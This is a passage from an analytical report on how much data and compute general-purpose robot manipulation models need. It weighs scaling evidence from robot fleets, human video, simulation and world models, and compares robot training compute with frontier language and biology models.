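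The limit c can change, however. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it to 3.85 mm, and changing the demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrations came from a program that realigned the peg twice at the mouth of the hole. It succeeded about 98 per cent of the time with a 5 mm gap, but the realignments were hard to learn from because the same view could be followed by different movements. The replacement program tried to push the peg straight in and failed about half the time. Xu and colleagues kept only its successes, which were easier to learn from.

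These results come from simulation, with one learning method and one training run for each combination of tolerance and dataset size. Real robots show a similar weakness. The Qwen model put the right object into a basket in 10 of 10 attempts, despite clutter and unfamiliar objects. On another robot, after 20 demonstrations of the task, it inserted a screw in 0 of 10 attempts. Xu and colleagues call breadth and precision "largely orthogonal", meaning that progress on one does little for the other. A data estimate that counts only homes and objects will therefore be too low for assembly work. But engineers have long achieved high precision with force control and exact models of the robot, which need no training data, so a general-purpose robot may not have to learn all of its precision from recordings.

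### What pretraining saves

A pretrained model does not have to learn each task from scratch. The Toyota Research Institute compared pretrained models with models trained on a single task, in 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. In demanding conditions, the pretrained models learned new tasks with three to five times less data.

Company results are consistent with this. Wu and colleagues found that, across eight tasks, LingBot-VLA did better with 80 demonstrations per task than π0.5 did with 130. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that Xiaomi's model averaged 75 per cent success on four new tasks, including loading laundry and refilling a printer, with about nine hours of data for each. π0.5 averaged 40 per cent with the same data.

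The largest gains come from Generalist, which tested three jobs: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. A model without pretraining succeeded 19 per cent of the time on average. GEN-0, with pretraining, reached 64 per cent, and GEN-1 reached 99 per cent with about an hour of robot data for each job. The gain from 19 to 64 per cent is good evidence for pretraining, because the two models were otherwise the same. The gain from 64 to 99 per cent is harder to interpret, because GEN-1 had more data and computing power but also used reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves through its own attempts, along with human guidance and new ways of running the model. Generalist chose the tasks, and it acknowledges that others it tried did not reach 99 per cent.

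By August 2026, the amount of data needed per task had fallen much further for simple tasks. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet. After a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training, the model succeeded 59 per cent of the time. Five minutes of data per task raised this to 83 per cent.

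Working back from these models gives a much lower requirement than matching language does. If an hour of robot data is enough to add a task, 10,000 tasks would need 10,000 hours on top of GEN-1's half a million. That total is larger than the 80,000 hours estimated by counting tasks separately, but nearly all of it comes from people wearing inexpensive devices, and the success rate on the tested tasks is 99 per cent instead of 90. This assumes that thousands of other tasks are as easy to add as folding a box. LingBot's score of 17 per cent on a broad benchmark casts doubt on that assumption, although LingBot had far less pretraining data and Generalist has not published results for any of its models on that benchmark.

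A robot that needs an hour of demonstrations for each new job could be valuable in a factory that packs phones all year, but a household robot would have to do most jobs without that help. Xiaomi's tests in unfamiliar rooms come closer to measuring that ability.

### Data from robots at work

If companies deployed limited robots early, as Goldberg proposes, customers would in effect pay for the data. A company would use conventional engineering to make a robot good enough for one job, then use the robot's recordings to improve it and move on to related jobs. Ambi Robotics' customers were paying for parcel sorting, and that work produced 22 years of data, or about 200,000 hours, ten times LingBot's training set.

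A large fleet would collect data far faster than any current project. Suppose 10,000 robots each work 16 hours a day:

10,000 × 16 × 365 ≈ 58 million hours a year

Such a fleet would record as much data as GEN-1's entire dataset in a little over three days. It would need about 17 years to reach a billion hours, while 100,000 robots would need less than two. A company that started with 1,000 robots and doubled its fleet every year would reach a billion hours in about seven and a half years, if factories could build robots that quickly.

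Paying people to collect this much data is also conceivable. A billion hours is a year's full-time work for about half a million people, and at $10 an hour their wages would come to $10 billion, before equipment and supervision. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* has a smaller target and describes its plan as a billion-dollar project that the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla could potentially afford.

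The fleet calculation is weak because it counts every hour equally. Thousands of industrial robots already work around the clock, but their owners save little of the data, partly because a robot that welds the same joint all day produces almost nothing new. If Lin and colleagues are right about variety, 10,000 robots in 10,000 different homes would produce far more useful data than 10,000 in a chain of similar warehouses. But robots with limited abilities can be profitable in warehouses first. A robot would also gain little from imitating its own recordings unless a person had corrected it or labels marked the good attempts, as they do for π0.7.

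A fleet also has to exist before it can collect data, and customers will not buy 10,000 general-purpose robots that do not yet work. A fleet could start with narrow jobs, but whether that can lead to general ability depends on how much learning to sort parcels helps a model with tasks such as washing dishes. Ambi's data alone is not enough to determine this.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

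Most of the range, from 80,000 hours to a billion or more, comes from disagreement about the goal. On the curve through Xiaomi's results, raising the target success rate from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the data needed by 2,000. In the peg task, halving the gap multiplies the data needed by more than 100 at the higher success rate. Allowing an hour of practice for each new job lowers the requirement to a level that Generalist may already have reached for some simple work. Two forecasters could agree on every measurement here and still differ a thousandfold because one is picturing a factory robot that can be trained and the other a household robot that needs no training.

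The remaining uncertainty is about the exponent, and better experiments could reduce it. Nobody has published real-robot success rates in unfamiliar places for one model across the whole range from 1,000 to 500,000 hours of data, on a broad set of tasks chosen by outsiders. Until someone does, the evidence supports fair confidence that the datasets companies are now building will be enough for many simple jobs, with some practice on each. There is almost no basis for estimating how many hours would make a robot 99 per cent reliable at unfamiliar work in any home, because the best available curve is compatible with both 60 million and 200 billion.

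## Can human video, simulation and world models replace robot data?

Robot recordings are slow to collect, so developers also look for training data that is easier to collect. Video of people at work is the most plentiful. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *HumanScale* that all public teleoperation data total about 20,000 hours. HumanNet, the web collection they drew on, has a million hours of human activity, over 800,000 of them egocentric (filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task). Simulation can produce robot experience faster than real time, and world models let a robot test actions without carrying them out.

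### Human video

The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) notes that most egocentric video has no action labels that a robot could execute. People and robots also have different bodies and viewpoints. Developers therefore estimate the labels with software that tracks the camera and the joints of each hand from frame to frame, then converts their motion into movements of a robot's wrist and fingers. A model can learn to predict these movements much as it would learn from teleoperation data.

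In *EgoScale*, a project led by NVIDIA, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA this way. In pretraining, the model learned to predict wrist and finger movements from 20,854 hours of egocentric video covering about 6,000 tasks in homes, shops and workshops. In mid-training, it learned from 344 tabletop tasks that both people and a robot had performed in front of matching cameras, with about 50 hours of human data and only 4 hours of robot data. The researchers then trained the model on robot demonstrations of each test task, usually 100 per task.

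The paper's scaling law is

L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln(D)

L is the average squared error in predicting people's wrist and hand movements on human videos held back from training. The line fits the results from five dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, almost perfectly (R² = 0.9983). The paper defines D as hours, but that would make the error negative at 20,000 hours, so D must be in thousands of hours. With D in thousands, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to about 0.015 at 20,000. The line cannot continue indefinitely, because it would reach zero error at about 3 million hours.

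The near-perfect fit therefore applies to predictions about people. Zheng and colleagues tested robots separately, without mid-training, on five tasks that included sorting cards and unscrewing bottle caps. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. That is good evidence that more human video helps a robot learn a task, but every version had also trained on robot demonstrations of that task.

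Mid-training mattered most when robot data were very scarce. Given one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, the full model folded a shirt in 88 per cent of attempts and unscrewed water bottles in 55 per cent. Versions that skipped either stage failed.

Ma and colleagues compared human video with robot data by pretraining the same model on 5,000 hours of one or the other, then training both versions on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On familiar tasks, the two versions had similar errors in predicting a robot's actions. On unfamiliar tasks, the error was about 20 per cent lower for the version pretrained on human video, and more pretraining on robot data did not consistently reduce it. The likely reason is that the robot data came from a limited set of laboratory scenes and tasks.

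That comparison covers only prediction error. In real-robot tests with unfamiliar objects, the version pretrained on human video succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts, while a model without such pretraining succeeded in none. Ma and colleagues did not report real-robot results for the version pretrained on robot data.

### Human video works better with robot data

A model may need varied robot data before it can learn much from human video. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues pretrained versions of π0.5 on increasingly varied robot data, then trained each version with and without a few hours of human video. The video showed something missing from the robot recordings, such as an unfamiliar kitchen or eggs being sorted by colour.

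Versions with little or no robot pretraining gained nothing from the video. For the version with the most varied pretraining, the video raised success at tidying a spice rack in the unfamiliar kitchen from 32 to 71 per cent, and egg-sorting accuracy from 57 to 78 per cent. Robot data and human video were complements in this experiment, so a company with a large robot dataset could get more out of the same video than a company without one.

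The video mostly taught the robot what to do and helped less with how to do it. In table clearing, adding human video cut reasoning errors, such as putting an object in the wrong place, from 39 to 13 per cent, but dexterity errors, such as missed grasps, rose from 61 to 65 per cent. Egg sorting was an exception, with dexterity errors falling from 43 to 15 per cent.

Two other experiments suggest that it helps to match the video to the robot's work. In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues tested three robots in different laboratories. Eight hours of varied human video did little by itself, but it helped when the training data also included two hours of people doing the robot's task in the robot's setting. Human data raised scores by up to 30 per cent overall, but one robot got worse at bagging groceries.

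In the Scale AI study *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026) added five hours of matched human video to five hours of robot data. In unfamiliar scenes, the success rate rose from 20 to 40 per cent for putting objects in a container and from 30 to 45 per cent for placing a cup on a saucer. In familiar scenes, it fell by ten percentage points on both tasks. The study did not test a model trained on ten hours of robot data, so part of the gain may have come simply from having more data.

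The largest reported test comes from a company evaluating its own model. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August that it had trained DYNA-2 on more than a million hours of human video. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that versions pretrained on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours, then trained further on some robot data, scored 20, 28, 45 and 53 per cent on 14 tasks. The score for turning a key in a lockbox rose from 0 per cent at 100,000 hours to 90 per cent at a million.

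These scores kept rising, but slowly. A thousandfold increase in video closed about 40 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, an eightfold increase in data from handheld grippers cut failures by almost half. The tasks and scoring differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that human video can contribute less than its quantity would lead us to expect.

### Simulation

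A simulator calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move. Developers can train a simulated robot by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule guides its practice, or record simulated demonstrations for a model to imitate. Xu and colleagues recorded the demonstrations for their precision experiments in simulation, so each extra one required only computing time.

Training in simulation has worked very well for walking. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot on a single graphics processor. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for uneven ground, and the controller then worked on the real robot.

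Walking is well suited to simulation. Engineers already have an accurate model of the robot's body, and its feet touch the ground at only a few points. Scoring is also simple, since the robot only has to move at the requested speed without falling. Developers can randomly vary the friction, weight and terrain during training so that real conditions fall within the range the controller was trained on. If a foot slips slightly, the robot can correct for it on the next step.

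Handling objects is harder to simulate than walking. Small errors in friction matter more, and the developer has to model each object as well as the robot, including how cloth folds and packaging bends. Each job also needs its own scoring rule, and success at unscrewing a lid is harder to write as a formula than walking speed.

OpenAI's robot hand learned delicate handling without any real demonstrations, but for only one object. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained its finger movements entirely in simulation, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. A conventional algorithm chose which face of the cube to turn. The real hand solved the cube in 60 per cent of attempts with simpler scrambles and 20 per cent with the hardest.

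More recent work often mixes simulated and real data. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, found that adding simulated demonstrations improved real-robot performance by 38 per cent on average, even when the simulation differed noticeably from the real scene. Simulation can replace most real data for learning to walk, but for general handling the evidence is much stronger for using it to supplement real data.

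A robot can also use different sources of training data for different parts of its body. When Zheng and colleagues tested their approach on a humanoid, the model trained on human video moved the arms and hands, while a separate controller called Homie, trained in simulation, handled balance and walking.

### World models

An action-conditioned world model learns from recordings of what a robot saw, what it did and what it saw next. *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can use such a model's predictions to evaluate other models, as well as for planning and training.

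Meta researchers and colleagues released RoboJEPA, a model designed for planning, in October 2026 (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026). They started with a separate model that had already learned to turn images into compact descriptions called features. They then trained RoboJEPA to predict the features of the next frame from earlier frames, the robot's state and its actions. They also trained it to predict several steps ahead from its own predictions, because small errors build up from step to step.

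To set a task, the operator supplies a picture of the finished result. The planner then looks for the sequence of actions a that minimises

‖ẑ(a) − z_g‖₁

Here ẑ(a) stands for the features predicted after those actions, z_g for the features of the goal picture, and the bars for the total absolute difference between them. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps the best, samples more like them and repeats. In the simulated tests, the robot carried out one action, then planned again. Planning several steps takes a few seconds with the largest model, which is too slow for quick reactions.

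Zholus and colleagues trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted their prediction error as

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C)

C is training compute, E is the error floor, and the exponent changes as compute grows. When fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters, the curve predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models two to three times more accurately than an ordinary power law. But its only input is compute, which combines the effects of larger models and longer training, so the curve does not measure the value of another hour of robot data.

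In simulated kitchens, models with lower prediction error were better at planning how to move the arm to a target, with or without an object in the gripper. When an appliance blocked the direct path, the relationship was weak, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. In the original training, models predicted only two steps from their own output. After the researchers extended this to ten steps and added sharper images, performance improved steadily with scale.

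On a real arm, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped objects in 67 per cent of attempts, lifted them in 50 per cent and completed a pick-and-place task in 27 per cent. The 4-billion-parameter model's rates were 60, 30 and 21 per cent. π0.5 did better at pick-and-place, with 53 per cent, but much worse at grasping and lifting. The comparison is rough because π0.5 received written instructions instead of a goal picture.

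RoboJEPA is weak evidence that world models can replace robot data, because it trained on 6,692 hours of recorded actions, 6,210 of them from real robots. Its errors were also close to the estimated floor, and Zholus and colleagues expect further progress to require more, and more diverse, interaction data. Its achievement is using existing recordings well, since the same model can pursue any goal that an operator can photograph, without demonstrations of that task.

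Other world models use much less robot data. V-JEPA 2-AC, an earlier Meta model, trained on over a million hours of internet video and then on fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. That was enough for it to plan simple manipulation with a real arm. The model in *DreamDojo* (2026) trained on 44,000 hours of egocentric video and then on a small amount of robot data. The video had no action labels, so the model inferred a substitute for each action. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, which predicts video and actions together and adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of data.

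NVIDIA's Cosmos models generate video of physical scenes, which developers can use as synthetic training data. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used video models to generate clips of a robot doing new tasks, estimated the actions in each clip and trained a robot on the results. A humanoid learned 22 new behaviours although its real demonstrations covered only picking up and placing objects. But a generated video can look convincing and still get the physics wrong. If a cup in the video sticks to a gripper that never closed on it, the robot learns a movement that will fail.

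World models are thus promising for planning and for adding variety, but their best results still start from real robot recordings.

### Does dexterity depend on touch?

Rodney Brooks thinks video leaves out touch, the most important information for learning dexterity. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and that people with numbed fingertips struggle to light a match even though they can see it. He argues that AI systems learned speech and vision from recordings that contained the relevant signals, and that nobody has collected a comparable record of touch.

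Some experiments with human video fit this objection. Kareer and colleagues found it hard to tell from video how far open a hand was while holding something, so their robot learned to control its gripper only from robot data. When Zheng and colleagues left finger movements out of pretraining, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Including finger movements helped a great deal, although they still don't reveal force.

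The counterargument is that robots can already do much with simple grippers and cameras. π0.5 cleaned unfamiliar kitchens using images and joint positions. The EgoScale robot used the same kinds of input to separate one card from a tight deck and move liquid with a syringe. Joint positions are also a crude substitute for touch, because a gripper that stops before fully closing is probably holding something. And when a teleoperator completes a task without being able to feel the object, this shows that touch was not essential.

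This is strong evidence that robots can learn useful dexterity from vision, but weaker evidence that they can be reliable, since an operator working by sight may succeed slowly or only after several tries. Brooks's objection remains plausible for tight fits, fragile objects and anything a hand hides from the camera. A good test would be to train the same model with and without touch sensors and compare how often each version fails on such tasks.

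Developers may also be able to collect or estimate the missing data. *Ego2Real* (2026) describes learning two-handed manipulation from egocentric video recorded with touch data, and *Ego2Contact* (2026) describes predicting touch from human video. If prediction works well, developers could add estimated touch data to existing video.

### How much robot data can an hour of video replace?

Researchers have measured this exchange rate for human video, mostly in small experiments. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reports results from two earlier projects, EgoMimic and MimicPlay. *HumanEgo* (2026) describes a test that divided a fixed 30 minutes of data between people and a robot. Using only human data worked best.

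| Experiment | Human data | Robot data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoMimic | 1 hour, added to 2 hours of robot data | 1 more hour, added to the same 2 hours | Score of 128 with the human hour and 74 with the robot hour |
| MimicPlay | 10 minutes | 3 hours | Roughly equivalent, according to its developers |
| *HumanEgo* | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 95 per cent success with human data and 65 per cent with robot data |
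| Kareer and colleagues | A few hours per task | A similar amount | Similar on two tasks, but 25 against 65 per cent at clearing a table |
| Ma and colleagues | 5,000 hours | 5,000 hours | Similar error on familiar tasks, 20 per cent lower with human data on unfamiliar ones |

In most of these tests, an hour of human video was at least as useful as an hour of robot data, and MimicPlay estimates that it was as useful as 18 hours. Much of this advantage comes from how quickly people can record demonstrations without a robot. EgoMimic reports 1,400 human demonstrations in an hour, compared with 135 using the robot, so an hour of human video could be more useful even if each demonstration was much less useful than a robot one. Human video also takes much less labour per demonstration. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports 214 demonstrations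 per person-hour for human video and 38 for teleoperation, which needed two people.

These rates should not be applied to all internet video. Most of the experiments used carefully recorded demonstrations of the task the robot would perform, and Kareer and colleagues found that the value of human video could fall to zero without varied robot pretraining. Even if an hour of human video were worth an hour of robot data, HumanNet's 800,000 egocentric hours would be less than a thousandth of the billion hours in the highest estimates of what a general-purpose robot needs. New recording could close that gap faster than teleoperation could. Recording a billion hours in a year would take half a million full-time workers, but they could wear cameras during their normal jobs, so their employers would already be paying their wages.

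There is no comparable exchange rate for simulation or world models. OpenAI used 13,000 simulated years in place of real practice to teach a robot hand to manipulate one cube, but nobody measured how much real practice the hand would have needed. Simulated hours are also so easy to generate that the ratio matters less than whether the skill transfers to a real robot at all. For world models, it is more useful to compare how much robot data they still need, which ranges from 30 minutes to adapt DreamZero to a new robot to thousands of hours to train RoboJEPA.

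## What does the gap in training compute show?

Robot models train with less data and far less computing power than language models. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that leading manipulation models used about a hundredth of the training compute of the largest AI models in any field. A forecaster might use this figure to judge how many years robotics is behind, or how much faster robots could improve if developers found a way to use the computing power that language models already get.

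### Measuring the gap

The study covers 26 models that their developers had tested on a real manipulation task. To track the leading models, Epoch AI kept only the 14 that ranked in the top five by training compute when they came out. It fitted one line to the logarithm of these models' compute over time and another to that of frontier models released since 2018.

| Fitted trend | January 2018 (FLOP) | August 2025 (FLOP) | Growth per year |
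|---|---|---|---|
| Leading manipulation models | 2.7 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 4.5 times |
| Frontier models | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.9 times |
| Frontier ÷ manipulation | 44 | 96 | |

The ratio seems to have doubled, but the manipulation trend line is too uncertain to confirm this. Its 90 per cent interval for August 2025 runs from 5.7 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the gap could be a factor of anywhere from about 20 to 400. The estimate is also more than a year old, and none of the ten newest entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from September to November 2026, updates it.

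Most of the compute in the totals for robot models went into training on text and images. Epoch AI counts all training that shaped any parameter affecting the robot's actions. The total for RT-2, a Google DeepMind VLA from 2023, therefore includes the training of the vision-language model it was built on and of two earlier models inside that one. Training on robot data takes much less compute. Among ten models for which the study separated it out, the largest amount was about 10^23 FLOP, for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5, or roughly a two-thousandth of the frontier level.

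The totals leave out the compute used to produce training data, which can exceed the compute used for training. NVIDIA's Cosmos world models supplied data for GR00T-N1, and the largest of them took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly 20 times GR00T-N1's own total.

The growth rate depends heavily on which models are in the sample. In PaLM-SayCan, from 2022, a Google language model chose the robot's next step from a list of skills. The system's training compute, including the language model's, was 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 90 times the trend at that date, and Epoch AI treats it as a major outlier. Inner Monologue, released a month earlier, used the same language model and has the same total. No later robot model in the sample used more, so the record stood for three years while the other leading models moved closer to it. The study also omits many models, including Gemini Robotics, because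 the researchers could not estimate their compute to within a factor of about 30. Google built Gemini Robotics on Gemini, so counting its full training history might have narrowed the gap considerably.

### Three years behind in compute

If robot training grows 4.5-fold a year, the time it needs to grow 100-fold is

ln(100) ÷ ln(4.5) ≈ 3.1 years

Looking backward gives a similar answer, because the frontier trend line passed 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in September 2022. But if both trends continued, robot developers would not catch up in 2028, because frontier models would by then use over 100 times as much compute as in 2025. The lag shrinks only if robot training compute grows faster than frontier training compute, which could happen if frontier growth slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes one such slowdown, a pause in pretraining caused by a shortage of chips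 and by cheaper ways of improving models.

A three-year lag in compute is a poor guide to the lag in ability. Among robot models, the ones trained with the most compute are not the most capable. π0.5 cleaned kitchens in unfamiliar homes after about 6 × 10^22 FLOP of training, a fortieth of PaLM-SayCan's total. Compute is not a reliable measure of ability for language models either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

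Robots' abilities also vary widely by task. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, report that robots in some warehouses pick and move goods with over 99 per cent reliability, while robots have shown only fragments of what assembling IKEA furniture requires. They consider transfer to new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck. The total FLOP used to train a model does not indicate how well it transfers.

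Letting a frontier model control the robot removes the compute gap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks. Astra chose every movement target, and conventional software converted the targets into joint movements. It averaged 22.5 per cent success over 2,100 trials, ahead of all 40 robot models on the public leaderboard, the best of which averaged 19.3 per cent. On precision tasks, Astra succeeded in only 4 per cent of trials, while one of those robot models reached 20 per cent. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged under 1 per cent with the same setup, so large-scale general training alone is not enough. The comparison with the robot models may favour Astra, because the language models received written task descriptions that the robot models did not.

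### Why robot models use so little compute

A standard approximation for language models shows how scarce data can hold compute down. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) gives it as

C = 6·N·D

Training compute in FLOP is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens the model processes in training. Suppose a company trains a 7-billion-parameter model on one pass through half a million hours of recordings, roughly the size of GEN-1's dataset. At 10 frames a second and 100 tokens a frame, the recordings come to 1.8 × 10^12 tokens, and training takes about 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten passes with a model ten times larger would take 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under 2 per cent of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a language model from xAI.

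Repeating the data more often helps only up to a point. When Xiaomi pretrained its model on 2,500 or 5,000 hours, the error on held-back recordings fell at first and then rose as training continued, a sign of overfitting. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* attributes the limited scale of robot models to scarce data "more than anything else". Yet Xiaomi used only 20,000 of its 100,000 hours for these comparisons because its compute budget was limited. With a larger dataset, extra compute may still help. By August 2026, Generalist had been training GEN-1.5 continuously for over eight months because every measure it tracked kept improving.

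Epoch AI doubts that budgets explain the gap, since many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories that also train much larger frontier models. The cost of a single run supports this view. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs in the high millions of dollars, so a run using π0.5's total training compute would cost well under a million. But this estimate excludes experiments and failed runs, and even a rich laboratory has to decide which projects get its chips.

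Robots also have to act before the scene changes, which favours small, fast models. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how strict this limit is, using vision-language models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. The researchers left each model unchanged and trained the same kind of action component on top. The largest system took 216 milliseconds to produce a batch of movements, less than twice the 115 milliseconds of the 2-billion-parameter system. Its vision-language model activates only part of its network for each token, and the researchers ran only the first half of its layers. On a real robot, the large system responded more slowly but plugged in a phone charger sooner. Its successful attempts took a median of 114 seconds, compared with 147 for the small system. The need for speed therefore does not rule out large models, although this one needed four data-centre processors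 instead of one.

Having a frontier model reason about each movement is much slower. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), 30 seconds of simulated locomotion took 250 calls to the model, averaging 40 seconds each. The simulation paused during each call, for a total of almost three hours.

Developers may also have expected little benefit from larger models. ameliakmichael argues in *How frontier AI models could leapfrog* that small vision-language models already recognise objects and instructions well enough, so better ones do not necessarily improve a robot's movements. Yu and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. In unfamiliar simulated kitchens, systems with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters succeeded in 43 to 46 per cent of attempts, and the 552-billion-parameter system in 55 per cent. On the real charger task, the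 largest succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and the smallest in 4. A version using π0.5's much smaller vision-language model, already trained on robot data, succeeded in 8. The 552-billion-parameter model also came from a different model family and received more tokens per observation, so its size may not explain the whole gain.

Robot hardware probably limits training compute mainly by limiting data. Robots are expensive, they break, and every recording or test takes time. Zhang and colleagues ran their main comparison in simulation partly because unsafe movements can damage equipment, as they did in the team's tests.

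One large experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would train models of several sizes on several amounts of robot data and measure real-robot success for each combination. On a fixed dataset, more compute would soon stop helping if data are the limit, but would keep helping if budgets are. If speed is the limit, large models would do well on slow tasks and badly on fast ones. To check the hardware, a person could steer the same robot through the task. If the person fails too, a better model may not help much. For now, scarce data look like the main cause, and budgets seem to matter more for smaller developers.

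### Is there a compute overhang?

A compute overhang is computing power that exists but cannot yet be used well, so progress could jump once another constraint eases. Epoch AI suggests robotics may have a large one. Frontier laboratories could train far larger robot models, and might do so quickly if data stopped being scarce.

There is enough computing power to scale up robot models, since one trained with 100 times more compute would need only about as much as one frontier model. But the results for RoboJEPA, Meta's world model for robots, suggest that adding compute would achieve little without more data. Its training runs ranged from 2 × 10^19 to 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP, not counting the earlier training of its image encoder. Up to a point, more compute brought new abilities. Zholus and colleagues found that a simulated arm learned to reach a position at around 10^20 FLOP, to get round an obstacle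 at around 10^21 and to push an object towards a target at around 10^22.

The gains from using more compute than the largest run look small. The curve that best predicted the larger models' results implies that another hundredfold increase in compute, on the same 6,692 hours of recordings, would cut prediction error on real-robot video by about 2 per cent. An ordinary power law, which predicted those results less well, implies about 8 per cent. Training the model to predict further ahead lowered the estimated error floor, so better methods can also lower this limit.

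A sudden jump would therefore probably need a sudden increase in useful data or a much better method. If robot datasets keep doubling, developers can enlarge training runs at the same pace, and the overhang will produce steady growth. A jump is more plausible if frontier models learn to extract robot actions from existing video or to build realistic simulations. ameliakmichael suggests both possibilities and warns that in either case, extrapolating from robot scaling laws could underestimate progress.

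Developers have already begun to use a different kind of overhang, the compute that went into general models. Under the rule that counts all earlier training, systems built on GPT-6 Astra would have little or no compute gap, even though nobody trained them for the robot. So far, this compute has helped more with understanding tasks than with controlling hands, and the systems work better when combined with others. In the Galbot Team's tests, Astra and π0.5 together succeeded in 48 per cent of attempts on a subset of RoboDojo tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) also recommends leaving precise execution to lower-level controllers.

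### Scientific models

Biology has a gap of similar size. Epoch AI catalogued 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, and the few with compute estimates range from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The largest of these used about a hundredth as much compute as frontier models.

The 6ND formula gives a rough estimate of a genome model's training compute if each nucleotide, or letter of DNA, counts as one token and the model reads the data once. Arc Institute's *Evo* describes a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 300 billion nucleotides. The model's successor, Evo 2, has 40 billion parameters and a dataset of 8.85 trillion nucleotides, according to NVIDIA.

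| Model | What it models | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo | Genomes | 1.3 × 10^22 | 6ND |
| Evo 2 | Genomes | 2.1 × 10^24 | 6ND |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | Developer's figure |
| GraphCast | Weather | At most 2 × 10^22 | 32 chips running at full speed for four weeks |

Training compute has grown more slowly for biology models than for frontier AI models. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by a factor of about 3.7 a year for protein language models since 2021 (range 2.0 to 6.0), and 2.2 a year for more specialised protein models since 2022 (range 1.1 to 7.4).

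Epoch AI considers the availability and quality of data a bigger constraint on biology models than compute. This view fits protein structure prediction, because laboratories have solved the structures of only a small fraction of proteins. Some companies are turning to private data. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs attributes the gains of its drug-design system partly to proprietary data, though new methods also contributed.

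Genome models have much more data available. In the university lecture *Large Genomics Models*, Maddison calls genomics the most abundant "free" data in biology. Evo 2 had about 220 nucleotides per parameter, whereas the Chinchilla team found that language models use compute best at about 20 tokens per parameter. If a similar ratio holds for DNA, the same data could support a model several times larger. Budgets are then a more likely limit than data, especially since universities produce most biology models and few could easily pay millions of dollars for one training run. Developers may also doubt that a larger model would be worth the cost. Latent Space's *ESM* reports that the abilities of protein models improve predictably with compute, yet the newer ESMC-6B has 6 billion parameters, compared with 98 billion for the largest ESM3.

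Weather models learn from a single atmospheric record that grows by only one year each year. GraphCast was trained with little compute, but it still outperformed a leading conventional forecasting system on most measures. Materials researchers calculate much of their own training data, so a materials model trained with little compute may still depend on a very large amount of computing to produce that data.

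## Why is there no agreed trend line for robot ability?

Computer vision researchers could track progress because they tested every new model on the same images, most famously those in ImageNet. Robotics has plenty of tests but no equivalent, so nobody can plot one score for the leading robots of several years to see how fast they are learning to handle objects.

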